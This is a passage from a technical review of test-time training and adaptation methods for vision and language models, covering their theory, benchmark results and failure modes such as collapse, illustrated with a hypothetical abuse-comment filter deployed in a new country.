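where μ′ and Σ′ describe the features of the new inputs. The encoder can still change, but the features as a whole have to stay close to those from training. In one severe case with the crescents, this raised accuracy from 50% to 93%.

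A handful of images isn't enough to estimate these statistics, so the program also keeps a queue of features from recent batches. With batches of 64 foggy images from a collection with 100 classes, the error was 40.3% without a queue and 36.0% with a queue of 16 batches.

Liu and colleagues also replaced rotation with a *contrastive* task. The program makes two altered versions of every image in a batch, and the network learns to produce similar features for versions of the same image and dissimilar features for versions of different images. They chose this task because developers had already found that features learned this way were useful for recognising objects. The next table gives error rates in per cent for each part of the method. In the last column, the model trained on computer-generated images and then classified real ones.

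| Method | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100, corrupted | CIFAR-10.1 | Synthetic to real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.1 | 61.2 | 12.1 | 58.7 |
| Rotation task | 14.3 | 40.4 | 11.0 | not reported |
| Feature matching only | 11.9 | 35.8 | 12.1 | 39.6 |
| Contrastive task only | 10.7 | 36.9 | 9.7 | 25.7 |
| Both (TTT++) | 9.8 | 34.1 | 9.5 | 22.5 |

Feature matching helped greatly with corrupted images but did not help on its own with CIFAR-10.1. Liu and colleagues offer an explanation for similar failures of other methods that rely on feature statistics. Artificial corruption shifts every image in much the same way, so correcting the averages corrects each image, but the differences between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1 vary from image to image.

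The contrastive task accounts for most of the gain on CIFAR-10.1, although some of that gain may come from better training before deployment. The table has only one row without adaptation, so it doesn't show how well the contrastive network would have done if it had stayed fixed.

Feature matching could also do harm if the class proportions have changed. Suppose one feature is 1 for abusive comments and 0 for acceptable ones. Its average was 0.2 in 2021, when 20% of comments were abusive. If that share has since halved, the correct average is 0.1, but the penalty would push the average back towards 0.2 by making acceptable comments look more abusive. Liu and colleagues exclude this case from their theory by assuming the proportions stay the same.

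### Reconstructing hidden parts of an image

*Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders* keeps the Y-shaped network but replaces rotation prediction with masked autoencoding, which suits more kinds of image. An *autoencoder* is a network that learns to reproduce its input. In the masked version, a program divides the image into small square patches, hides 75% of them, and has the network fill in the missing pixels. Rotation is often too easy to predict in outdoor scenes, because the horizon alone reveals the angle. It can be too hard in pictures taken from above, because a lizard seen from above looks equally plausible at any angle. In almost any natural image, the network can predict missing patches from their surroundings, but doing so is not trivial.

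The researchers compared rotation with reconstruction where rotation should be weakest, on five classes that look much the same at any angle, including jellyfish and spaghetti squash. They tested 50 images from each class with four types of corruption, for 1,000 classifications per method. Test-time training with rotation reduced the number of correct answers by 18, while reconstruction increased it by 83. Each method started from its own network, so the changes are more comparable than the totals.

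The researchers also changed how the model was trained before deployment. They froze an encoder already trained for reconstruction and trained only the main head on its features. If they had also trained the encoder for recognition, it would have developed features that the main head relied on but that weren't needed for reconstruction, and updates during deployment could then have destroyed them.

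For each new image, the program takes 20 gradient steps on differently masked copies and then resets the model. Accuracy depended on the *optimiser*, the rule that turns gradients into updates. With AdamW, the optimiser from the original training, accuracy rose at first and then fell. This is a problem in deployment, where there are no labels to show when to stop. With plain gradient descent, accuracy was still rising slowly after 20 steps.

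On ImageNet images corrupted at the highest severity, average accuracy rose from 32% to 43%. A network trained for recognition in the usual way and then left fixed reached 34%. Sun and colleagues' method had gained only two points from single images, though with a much smaller network. Accuracy also rose from 15.3% to 21.3% on natural photographs that ImageNet models find difficult, and from 31.3% to 38.9% on drawings, cartoons and other renditions. On old yearbook portraits, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.2 points.

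The paper explains these gains as a compromise between two kinds of error. A fixed model is biased towards its training data. A model that learned only from the new image would have no such bias, but one image is too little to learn from, so its predictions would vary wildly. In a simplified linear version, the program combines Σ, the covariance of the training data, with an estimate from the single corrupted input x̃:

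M(α) = (1 − α)Σ + αx̃x̃ᵀ

The model uses only the training data at α = 0 and only the new input at α = 1. The theorem shows that some α above zero gives a lower expected error than α = 0.

This is more concrete than a condition on gradients because it identifies a task that works. However, it doesn't specify which α to use, and it describes corruption as a particular kind of linear transformation. It also assumes that the right answer depends on the clean image in the same way as in training, so it doesn't cover concept shift.

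### Choosing the self-supervised task

Liu and colleagues derived a formula for what happens if adaptation goes on too long. Suppose the encoder ends up keeping no more information about the main label m than the self-supervised label s provides. Under their assumptions, the accuracy on the main task is then

Σₛ P(s) Σₘ P(m|s)²

In a two-class task where each self-supervised label goes with one main label 90% of the time, the accuracy is 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%. At 60%, the accuracy is 52%, barely better than guessing.

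A randomly chosen rotation angle gives no information about the object in a picture, so with ten equally common classes the formula gives chance accuracy of 10%. Rotation still helped in practice, presumably because a few small steps left most of the encoder's earlier knowledge intact. The formula is therefore more useful as a warning about prolonged adaptation than as a prediction of how well a task will work after ten steps.

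*Adaptive Test-Time Training for Predicting Need for Invasive Mechanical Ventilation* (2025) also uses information theory to bound the error on the main task in terms of how that task relates to the self-supervised task. It assumes that the self-supervised label is connected to the main label only through the shared features.

The tasks are most closely related when the input itself restricts the right answer. In *Test-Time Training Can Close the Natural Distribution Shift Performance Gap*, Zalbagi Darestani, Liu and Heckel (2022) reconstructed images from incomplete MRI measurements. Their self-supervised loss measures whether the reconstructed image is consistent with the scanner's measurements, as any correct image must be, apart from noise. The method closed 87% to 99% of the gap to a target oracle, but using a separate denoising task instead didn't work. The wording of a comment doesn't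 restrict its label the way MRI measurements restrict the image.

Other researchers try to make the two tasks agree during training. *CTA* (2025) addresses the problem that the tasks' gradients can conflict in joint training. It first trains two identical networks separately, one on each task. It then freezes the main-task network and trains the self-supervised network to reproduce the frozen network's features while continuing with its own task. *T3R* (2026) works with networks for graphs, meaning data made up of linked items. It learns to rotate the gradients of the two tasks into closer agreement. The main task has no gradient in deployment, so the method constructs a substitute from the self-supervised gradient.

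The choice of task also matters for language models, which predict the next *token* (a word or piece of a word). *In-Place Test-Time Training* (2026) compares updates based on the next token with updates based on reproducing the current one. Under the paper's assumptions, using the next token raises the expected score of the correct answer by at least a guaranteed amount, while using the current token hardly changes it.

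Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, conclude from the theory so far that test-time adaptation is not guaranteed to work in every case. The self-supervised task has to suit the main task, the original training and the shift in deployment. They cite the MRI researchers' proof that checking consistency with the data gives the best possible estimate in a simple linear denoising problem, but only when the shift is a change in the amount of noise. They also cite *Test-Time Training Provably Improves Transformers as In-context Learners* (2025), which links the gain in simplified language-model networks to how well the initial training matches the target.

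Developers can improve the match between the two tasks before deployment, but only with the labels they have by then, which for the comment filter are from 2021. Closer agreement with those labels would help the filter recognise new slang for an old insult. But if the insult had become friendly, closer agreement could make the filter less accurate, because each update might move it more reliably towards the old judgement.

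To find out which effect is stronger, the company could have people in the second country label a few hundred comments, then test the filter on those comments with and without updates. It should compare the results separately for comments with new slang and comments with the old insult, since a gain on one could hide a loss on the other.

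## Adapting a finished model, and keeping it from collapsing

Test-time training has to begin before deployment, so a company that bought its filter from a vendor, or no longer has the training data, can't use it. The company can still adapt the finished model to the comments it receives. A survey by Niu and colleagues describes methods that update normalisation layers, prompts, small added modules, the inputs themselves or every parameter of a model. Many update the normalisation layers, which keep the numbers inside a network within a steady range.

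### Replacing the normalisation statistics

A batch-normalisation layer takes a number h that the network has calculated from an input, and turns it into

γ(h − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of h over the training data, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. In deployment, the layer normally uses the stored values of all four. *Batch-normalisation adaptation* replaces μ and σ with the mean and standard deviation of h over a batch of new inputs. If fog lowers h by the same amount in every photograph, subtracting the new mean cancels the effect.

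*When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) tested this on the corrupted versions of CIFAR-10. Replacing the statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average, without gradient steps.

Vianna, Chaudhary and colleagues (2024) point out in *Channel-Selective Normalization for Label-Shift Robust Test-Time Adaptation* that the method treats every change in the statistics as unwanted covariate shift. But a change in class proportions also moves the mean. Suppose the filter calculates one hostility score per comment, and the company trained it on equal numbers of abusive and acceptable comments. Acceptable comments scored 2 on average and abusive ones 6, and the scores in each group followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean was 4, so the filter subtracts 4 from each score and hides the comment if the result is positive.

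The table compares this rule with one that subtracts the mean of a large new batch. In two rows, people in the second country write more bluntly, which raises every score by 3.

| Scores | Share abusive | Errors with the stored mean | Errors with the batch mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 2% | 2% |
| Raised by 3 | 50% | 42% | 2% |
| Unchanged | 10% | 2% | 31% |
| Raised by 3 | 10% | 76% | 31% |

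When half the comments are abusive, recentring removes the shift completely. When only a tenth are abusive, the mean of the unchanged scores is 2.4 instead of 4, and the filter hides about a third of the acceptable comments. Dividing by the standard deviation wouldn't help, because it doesn't change which results are positive.

Jang and Chung (2024), in *Label Distribution Shift-Aware Prediction Refinement for Test-Time Adaptation*, found the same pattern in a real network. They trained it on equal numbers of images per class and tested it on corrupted images whose most common class was 100 times as frequent as the rarest. Batch-normalisation adaptation did worse than no adaptation, and the common classes lost the most accuracy. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) introduced TTAB, a benchmark of ten methods, and found that none of them could handle every common type of distribution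 shift.

A batch can be unbalanced even if the whole stream is not. If a batch contained only abusive comments, its mean score would be 6 and about half of them would get through. Very small batches are also a problem, because a few inputs give a poor estimate of the mean. With a batch of one, the filter in the example would subtract each comment's score from itself and always get zero.

Batches that mix several shifts also cause problems, because no single mean suits both foggy and noisy photographs. *BoTTA* (2025) found that none of the methods it tested significantly improved on the original model when it mixed several corruptions of CIFAR-10. However, one method did gain from a mixture on a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches.

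Vianna and colleagues reduce the damage by replacing statistics only in the parts of the network that respond least to an input's class, but finding those parts requires labelled training data. Another option is a network with *layer normalisation*, which most language models use. It calculates statistics from each input separately, so it doesn't depend on the batch. A filter built on a language model that uses it would avoid these batch problems, but it couldn't benefit from batch-normalisation adaptation.

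### Making predictions more confident

Tent, the best-known method for adapting a finished model, replaces the statistics and then adjusts γ and β by *entropy minimisation*. Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is:

H = −Σ p_c ln p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum covers all classes. With two classes, H ranges from 0 for a certain prediction to ln 2, or 0.69, for an even split. For each batch, Tent calculates the average entropy of the predictions and moves γ and β a small step in the direction that reduces it. It keeps the change for the next batch.

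The reasoning behind Tent was that models tend to be right more often when they are confident. But making a prediction more confident doesn't make it right. Suppose the filter gives a comment a probability p = 60% of being abusive, and let z be the logarithm of the odds. For simplicity, suppose the program adjusts z directly. The gradient of the entropy is −p(1 − p)z, so a step of size η multiplies z by 1 + ηp(1 − p). With η = 5, three steps have this effect:

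| Steps | Probability of abuse | Entropy | Loss if the comment is abusive | Loss if it is acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| 1 | 71% | 0.60 | 0.34 | 1.24 |
| 2 | 86% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 2.96 |

The loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability the filter gives to the true label. If people in the target country consider the comment friendly, the filter starts out slightly favoring the wrong label and ends up giving it almost all the probability. Entropy falls by the same amount whichever label is right.

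In this example, z never changes sign, so the update can't overturn a prediction. Tent can overturn predictions because all inputs share the same γ and β, so learning from one input changes the answers to others. To test how much this matters, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, took noisy ImageNet pictures, removed the 45% that the model had classified correctly, and adapted the model only to those it had got wrong. Accuracy on a separate set still rose by 10.50%, compared with 12.38% when the model adapted to all the pictures.

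They explain this by how the features of the new images move. Entropy minimisation draws the features into tighter groups. At first these groups stay close to the features of the training classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps the groups drift away from the training features, and accuracy falls. The groups became tighter in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling, so their tightness can't show when to stop. The turning point also differed between datasets.

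Entropy minimisation may contribute little even to Tent's early gain. In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Tent raised accuracy by an average of 13.29 points, only 1.12 more than replacing the statistics alone did.

### Training on pseudo-labels

Other methods label each new input with the class the model predicts as most probable, then train the model on this *pseudo-label* as if it were correct. The comment with a 60% probability of abuse would be labeled "abusive". The gradient on its score would be p − 1 = −0.4, about four times as large as the entropy gradient, so an early mistake can do more damage.

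To limit such damage, some methods take their pseudo-labels from a *teacher*, a second copy of the model that changes more slowly than the one being trained. This smooths out brief errors, but a persistent error eventually reaches the teacher too. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found that newer methods with a teacher also had problems in long streams, although in theory the teacher should have prevented them.

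### What happens in long streams

An adapting model can train on its own mistakes and then make more of them. The worst case is *collapse*, where the model gives nearly every input the same few labels. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, use the word more broadly, for any adapted model that becomes less accurate than the original. They suspected that existing tests were too short to reveal collapse, so they built streams of 7.5 million ImageNet pictures, ten times as long as the usual test, in which one corruption gradually replaces another.

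The table gives average accuracy in per cent for a standard network. ETA minimises entropy but learns only from confident predictions that differ from its usual ones. EATA adds to ETA a penalty for moving away from the original parameters. CoTTA uses a teacher and restores 0.1% of the parameters to their original values at every step. RDumb, the researchers' own deliberately simple method, uses the same training signal as ETA and resets the whole model every 1,000 batches.

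| Method | Usual stream | Long stream, easy | Long stream, medium | Long stream, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA and ETA did well on the usual stream, so a developer who relied on it would have judged them safe. Replacing the statistics helped at every level of difficulty and never caused a collapse, presumably because each batch starts from the original parameters, so errors can't build up. Of the methods that keep their updates between batches, only EATA and RDumb performed better than the unadapted network throughout.

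Tent can look much better in shorter tests. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* found no collapse over 256 batches, but each long stream in *RDumb* contained about 117,000 batches. *BP-TTA* (2026) reports that Tent and CoTTA collapsed on all three ImageNet networks it tested, so the problem isn't confined to one benchmark.

### Signs of trouble inside the model

In *Adapt in the Wild*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used entropy minimisation to adapt a network to ImageNet pictures with moderate and severe noise. The network adapted normally under moderate noise, but under severe noise it ended up giving every picture the same label. As it collapsed, its gradients grew sharply and then fell almost to zero, because a model that assigns nearly all probability to one label for every picture has little entropy left to reduce.

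Two other measures also changed. *Redundancy*, how strongly the features duplicate one another, stayed stable while accuracy improved, then rose steeply at the collapse. *Inequity* is how confidently the network assigns the average of all the features to one class. A network that treated the classes evenly would have low confidence in any one class for that average. Inequity started to grow faster early, before the collapse was complete.

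A model can become unreliable without collapsing. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) used Tent to adapt a network to noisy CIFAR-10 images. The network's calibration error, the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose steadily to three times its initial value. Overconfidence also undermines any later correction for class proportions. In the earlier example, correcting for a 10% share of abuse lowered a probability of 60% to 14%. If adaptation first raises the 60% to 95%, the same correction gives 68%, and the filter hides the comment.

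Low entropy is therefore weak evidence that adaptation has succeeded. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) adapted a model five times with the same settings but different random seeds. Final entropy varied only from 0.241 to 0.249, while accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. The run with the lowest entropy had the second-lowest accuracy.

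### What protection costs

One way to protect a model is to keep unreliable inputs out of its updates. ETA and RDumb learn only from predictions whose entropy is below 40% of the maximum. Under this rule, a two-class comment filter would learn only from comments where it gives one label a probability of at least about 92%. The 60% comment would have no effect, but the filter would still learn from a mistake it made with 95% confidence. It would also ignore many comments with unfamiliar slang, which it most needs to learn from.

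SAR, which *Adapt in the Wild* extends, combines such a threshold with a search for parameters where small changes have little effect on entropy. For each update, it finds the small parameter change that would increase entropy most, calculates the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This makes the model less sensitive to a few misleading inputs but requires a second gradient calculation. The extended version, SAR², also penalises redundancy and inequity. It stores average features for each predicted class so that it can apply these penalties with small or unbalanced batches. In one test with changing class proportions, its accuracy was 21.9% higher than SAR's.

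Anchoring keeps the adapted model close to the original. ETA and EATA differ only in the anchor, so comparing them shows its effect. On the usual stream, where ETA was stable, the anchor lowered accuracy from 43.8% to 41.8%. On the medium long stream, it raised accuracy from 1.1% to 35.4%. But the anchor failed with a vision transformer, a different type of network, whose accuracy at the same level was 42.0% without adaptation, 38.5% with EATA and 50.2% with RDumb.

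Resetting can hurt accuracy too. With batches of 64, RDumb discards what it has learned after every 64,000 images. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* shows accuracy dropping sharply after each reset, and argues that one fixed interval is unlikely to suit every stream. If a comment filter served two countries, a reset could make it suddenly block comments it had been letting through.

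SAR resets the model only when a moving average of entropy falls below a very low threshold, because collapsed models are abnormally confident. Across all the experiments in *Adapt in the Wild*, SAR reset the model three times and SAR² never did. The rule can detect only failures that produce extremely low entropy, so it wouldn't have separated the 33% run from the 45% run in the experiment by Shamsi and colleagues.

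### Alarms that need no new labels

The simplest check is to monitor the proportions of the model's predictions. If the filter suddenly marks 95% of comments as acceptable, something has probably gone wrong. This assumes that the true proportions are fairly stable and that predictions become lopsided as a model fails. Jang and Chung found that the second assumption can fail. As they made the classes in each batch less equal, the average predictions at first became more lopsided too. Under the most extreme imbalance, accuracy was still falling, but the average predictions looked balanced again because the model's confidence had dropped on everything. Adding a measure of average confidence resolved the ambiguity in their tests.

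*The Entropy Enigma* uses changes of prediction to estimate accuracy. The method has four steps:

1. Have the original model classify 1,000 new images.
2. Adapt it for 1,000 steps and classify the same images again.
3. Count the images whose label changed, giving more weight to those on which the model was initially more confident.
4. Convert the weighted count x into an estimated accuracy, in per cent, with the curve 0.00036x² − 0.32x + 75.66.

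A count of 100 gives an estimate of 47%. Across 23 datasets, the estimates were off by an average of 5.75 points, less than with earlier methods. The researchers fitted the curve to labelled ImageNet images, some clean and some corrupted, so the method assumes that label changes and accuracy are related in the same way on the new data. Two countries with identical comments but different ideas of abuse would get the same estimate.

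*Protected adaptation* first tests whether anything has changed, which it can do with a bet. Suppose the original filter was uncertain about 10% of comments in 2021. A monitoring program starts with one imaginary coin, doubles its money after each comment the filter is uncertain about, and loses a ninth of it after any other comment. If the filter is still uncertain about 10% of comments, the bet is fair, since 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1. The program then has at most a 1% chance of reaching 100 coins, however long it runs. If the share has risen to 20%, the program typically needs about 100 comments to get there.

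The model adapts only as such evidence builds up, and it adapts towards the earlier spread of entropies rather than reducing entropy without limit. The test assumes that each comment has a 10% chance of being uncertain whatever came before it, which isn't true in a heated discussion. The adaptation assumes that a well-adapted filter would be as confident about the new comments as it was about the old ones. If the new comments are harder to judge, adapting will make the filter overconfident.

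*Risk monitoring* tracks a model's performance as it adapts. *Adapt in the Wild* mentions one such program, TTA-Monitor, which raises an alert when the model is at risk of collapse. Without new labels, a monitor has to estimate the error rate from something else, such as the share of low-confidence predictions, with a threshold set using labelled source data. This assumes that confidence is still related to error as it was on the source data. Entropy minimisation can weaken that relation by making wrong predictions more confident, so the monitor may miss errors.

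### Choosing settings without target labels

Every method has settings, such as the learning rate, that can determine whether adaptation helps. *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* found these settings very hard to choose, because in a stream each update depends on earlier batches.

Researchers can avoid poor settings by trying several and checking the results against the test data's true labels, which a company with unlabelled comments doesn't have. Suppose three learning rates change a filter's accuracy by +4, −1 and −21 points. A researcher would choose the best rate and report a gain of 4 points, while a company choosing at random would lose 6 points on average. Labels also let a researcher stop adaptation when accuracy peaks, which helps a lot if early gains later reverse.

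Cygert, Sójka and Trzciński (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared ways to choose settings for test-time adaptation. The label-free ones worked reasonably well in most cases, but the only ones that worked consistently used either a few labelled test examples or the original training data. Only one adaptation method was robust to the choice of settings, and it reset the model at every step. *A Large Scale Benchmark for Test Time Adaptation Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) warns that entropy, a common substitute for labels in choosing settings, fluctuates widely between hospitals.

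*If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) recommends choosing settings on held-out types of corruption, then keeping them fixed for every other dataset. The company could do something similar with its own labelled history by adapting the 2021 filter to comments from 2023, choosing the settings that work best, and fixing them before switching the filter on in the second country. This is a fair test as long as comments differ between the two countries in much the same way as they changed over two years at home, which may not be true.

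### How quickly a model can recover

Even with good settings, a model needs time to adapt after each shift. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines *recovery complexity* as the number of steps after a shift until the probability that the model's excess error exceeds a chosen level ε stays at or below δ. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1, the model has recovered once its chance of being more than 0.05 above the target error stays at or below 10%.

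They prove a lower bound on this time that holds for any algorithm, and an upper bound for an adaptation algorithm. The two bounds grow at the same rate, so no algorithm could greatly improve on that rate under the same assumptions. They also show that a lower target for the excess error means a longer recovery. If the stream shifts again before the model has had time to recover, the theory doesn't guarantee that the model will reach the target.

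Similar inputs slow recovery down, because each adds less new information. If the dependence between batches shrinks by a factor ϱ with every step, a batch of B inputs is worth only

B / (1 + 4√ϱ/(1 − √ϱ))

independent ones. With ϱ = 0.25, a batch of 64 is worth about 13. Comments from a single argument would probably resemble one another more than comments drawn from the whole site, so the filter would learn less from each batch of them.

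Like Sun and colleagues' theorem, the theory assumes that the gradients of the label-free loss and the main loss broadly agree, which a company can't check without labels. It also assumes that the parameters stay near their original values, so its guarantees don't cover a model that has drifted far enough to collapse.

The result is also limited because Zhou and colleagues measure excess error relative to the model that minimises the label-free loss near the starting point, not perfect accuracy. If the old insult has become friendly, even that model may keep hiding comments containing it, so the filter could count as fully recovered while still applying the 2021 labelling rule.

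## Test-time training in language models

The methods described so far update a model using only the inputs it receives. In research on language models, "test-time training" has come to mean almost any change to a model's weights while it answers. The model may train on similar texts from a database, on worked examples in the prompt, or on its own answers. Niu and colleagues observe that researchers now often use such updates to improve a model's abilities in general, not only to handle distribution shift. The choice of training data matters for the comment filter because worked examples contain labels, which can convey a new labelling rule.

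### Layers that use training as memory

Some researchers use the same name for something different, as Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*. A standard language model looks back at every earlier token of a text, which becomes expensive when the text is long. A test-time training layer instead keeps a compact memory in the form of *fast weights*, which, as *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026) explains, earlier tokens write and later tokens read. *In-Place Test-Time Training* describes the writing step as associating a key k with a value v. In a simple version, the layer takes a gradient step that brings Wk closer to v:

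W′ = W + η(v − Wk)kᵀ

Suppose W starts at (0, 0) and the step size η is 1. Storing the value 1 under the key (1, 0) changes W to (1, 0), and reading with that key returns 1. If the layer then stores the value 0 under the overlapping key (0.6, 0.8), W becomes (0.64, −0.48), and reading with the first key returns 0.64 instead of 1.

Later text can therefore erode what the layer stored earlier. Kim and Kothari (2026), in *Delayed Supervision for Test-Time Language Models*, tried to counter this by training models to answer questions about events long after those events appeared in the text. Scores on a test of long documents rose by 5.48 points for one model and 1.32 for another, although some of the gain may come from practice at answering questions. These layers help a model use a long document but aren't meant to adapt the model to a new country or year.

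### Training on similar texts

The first of the procedures that could help with a shift comes from Hardt and Sun (2023), in *Test-Time Training on Nearest Neighbors for Large Language Models*. Their database was the Pile, a collection of 210 million text sequences from 22 sources, including web pages, books and program code. For each new text, the program takes four steps:

1. Find the 50 most similar sequences in the database.
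2. Train the model to predict the tokens of each one, with a single gradient step per sequence, starting with the most similar. (Long sequences take several steps.)
3. Measure how well the model predicts the new text.
4. Restore the original weights.

The measure is *bits per byte*, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. The table gives results for the larger of two versions of GPT-2, a language model from 2019.

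| Type of text | Frozen model | Similar texts in the prompt | Trained on similar texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 22 sources | 1.07 | 1.06 | 0.85 |
| Program code | 1.95 | 1.88 | 0.51 |
| European Parliament debates | 1.96 | 1.96 | 1.15 |
| Company emails | 1.44 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Wikipedia | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| Books (BookCorpus2) | 0.96 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Training on the retrieved texts worked much better than putting them in the prompt, but the comparison put prompting at a disadvantage because GPT-2 can take in only about a thousand tokens at a time and had not been trained to use retrieved text. Current models accept far longer prompts, so these results don't reliably show which approach would work better with them.

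Using the same text for search and testing could also have inflated the gain. Hardt and Sun checked this by searching for training texts with the first half of each test text and testing on the second half. For the smaller GPT-2, training then reduced bits per byte to 83% of the frozen model's value, compared with 82% in the original test, so the overlap explains very little of the gain.

The gains were largest for kinds of text that barely appeared in GPT-2's training data. GPT-Neo, which had already been trained on the whole Pile, benefited much less. Zhou, Lindqvist and Li (2025), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated the experiment with 20 similar texts instead of 50. The larger GPT-2's bits per byte fell to 65% of the original value on parliamentary debates and 27% on code. GPT-Neo's fell to 73% on code, in an incomplete run, but rose to 113% on the debates.

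One would hope for this pattern under covariate shift. The filter could learn how people in the second country use the new slang from a database of their recent comments, but the comments would have no labels, so it would not learn what offends people there. Hardt and Sun suggest that their method might help under-represented groups, because it improved results most on some of the smallest collections in the Pile, such as the emails and debates, though these are types of document rather than groups of people.

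Speed would be another problem. In the reproduction, the smaller GPT-2 took about 13 seconds per Wikipedia text on an older graphics card, even with only 20 similar texts.

### Specialisation

GPT-Neo's results suggest that the benefit of test-time training should disappear once a model has trained on almost everything. *Specialization after Generalization* (Hübotter, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) argues that some of it can remain. A model has to represent far more concepts than its features have dimensions, so the concepts share dimensions and interfere. Only a few concepts matter for any one input. By training briefly on similar examples, the model can represent those few more accurately at the expense of the rest.

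They tested this on ImageNet with features from CLIP. For every test image, they retrained only the final layer on the 50 most similar training images and their labels. Accuracy rose from 78.3% to 79.4%. The gains were local, as the theory predicts. When they tried ten of these retrained layers on all the test images, accuracy was 77.0%, below that of the original layer. The contrast was stronger for handwritten digits. Retraining raised accuracy from 98.6% to 99.0% when each layer was used only on the digit it was retrained for, but the retrained layers got only 36.4% of all digits right.

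The theory compares a single model for all inputs with one fitted to a neighbourhood. In a simplified case with d₁ concepts in d₂ dimensions, the single model's squared error is

1 − d₂/d₁

With 1,000 concepts in 250 dimensions, the error is 0.75, when a model that always predicted zero would have an error of 1. The local model's error is at most proportional to

σ² s log(d₁/s) / k

where s is the number of concepts active in an input, k the number of similar examples and σ² the noise in their labels. The total number of concepts hardly matters here, because it appears only inside the logarithm. Noise matters more. Abuse labels are noisy, so the filter would need more examples than a digit classifier to learn as much.

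Larger models have more dimensions, so they should gain less from test-time training. In tests with the Qwen2.5 family of language models, its advantage over a frozen model did shrink as models grew. The largest model that Hübotter and colleagues could adapt on their graphics card had 7 billion parameters, so the benefit for much larger models is uncertain.

Specialisation also makes a model follow the labels in its database more closely. If the database contains the 2021 comments and their labels, the filter becomes better at applying the 2021 rule. It would need examples labelled in the second country to move towards that country's rule.

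### New facts and outdated ones

Bits per byte measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from knowing the information in it. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Song, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this difference with made-up access codes. They trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, for one gradient step on a sentence containing a code. They then removed the sentence and asked for the code directly, with a reworded question, or after a delay.

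The models gave the right code a higher probability than before, but never enough to produce it, so each model got none of its 48 questions right. A stronger update to the smallest model raised direct recall to 35 of 48, but unrelated behaviour was then intact in only 14 of 144 checks, down from 141.

Retrieval did much better in the easiest condition. A keyword search found the right sentence for all 48 questions, and the smallest model answered them all correctly when given that sentence. But when the store held both an old and a current version of a fact, the search never ranked the right sentence first in 24 attempts. The best results on changed facts came from a memory in which the new fact replaced the old one. It produced only the corrected code in 68 of 72 cases and both the old and corrected codes in the other four, while the one-step weight update produced neither code in any of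 the 72.

These were small models, single sentences and mostly single gradient steps, so a better method of updating weights might succeed. *Engram Injection* (2026) proposes a less demanding measure for changed facts:

m = log p(new answer) − log p(old answer)

If a model takes the date into account, m should be positive for questions about dates after the change and negative for questions about dates before it. But m compares only two answers, so a model could rank the new code above the old one and still reply with something else, as happened in all 72 of Song and colleagues' cases.

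If the company's definition of abuse changes, it is therefore safer to replace the old guidelines with the new ones in the material the filter can retrieve. Keeping both versions would recreate the condition in which retrieval failed.

### Training on worked examples

People often give a language model a few solved examples in the prompt. Akyürek and colleagues also train the model on those examples. If there are ten, they put nine in the prompt and train the model to give the answer to the tenth. They repeat this with each example held out in turn and the other nine in various orders. They use LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, and each task has its own set. The model then answers new questions with all ten examples in its prompt.

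"The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning" reports results for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 text reasoning tasks. The model scored 40.9% with no examples, 50.5% with ten in the prompt and 57.8% after training on the same ten. It scored only 51.5% when trained on each question and answer separately. Test-time training raised accuracy by at least two points on 12 tasks and lowered it by at least two on two others. One of those two was evaluating logical expressions, where accuracy fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

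Of the four tasks with the largest gains, two follow clear rules, matching brackets and ordering adjectives. The other two, choosing the funniest alteration of a name and recommending similar films, depend on taste, so they are closer to judging abuse. They still don't test whether a model can switch between two groups' tastes, because only one answer to each question counts as right.

The same approach raised accuracy from 18.3% to 47.1% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles in which a few solved grids show a hidden rule. In 2024, that was a high score for a model of that size. The same comparison lists OpenAI's o3, which reasons at length before answering, at 82.8%, so updating weights is not the only way to make progress on such puzzles.

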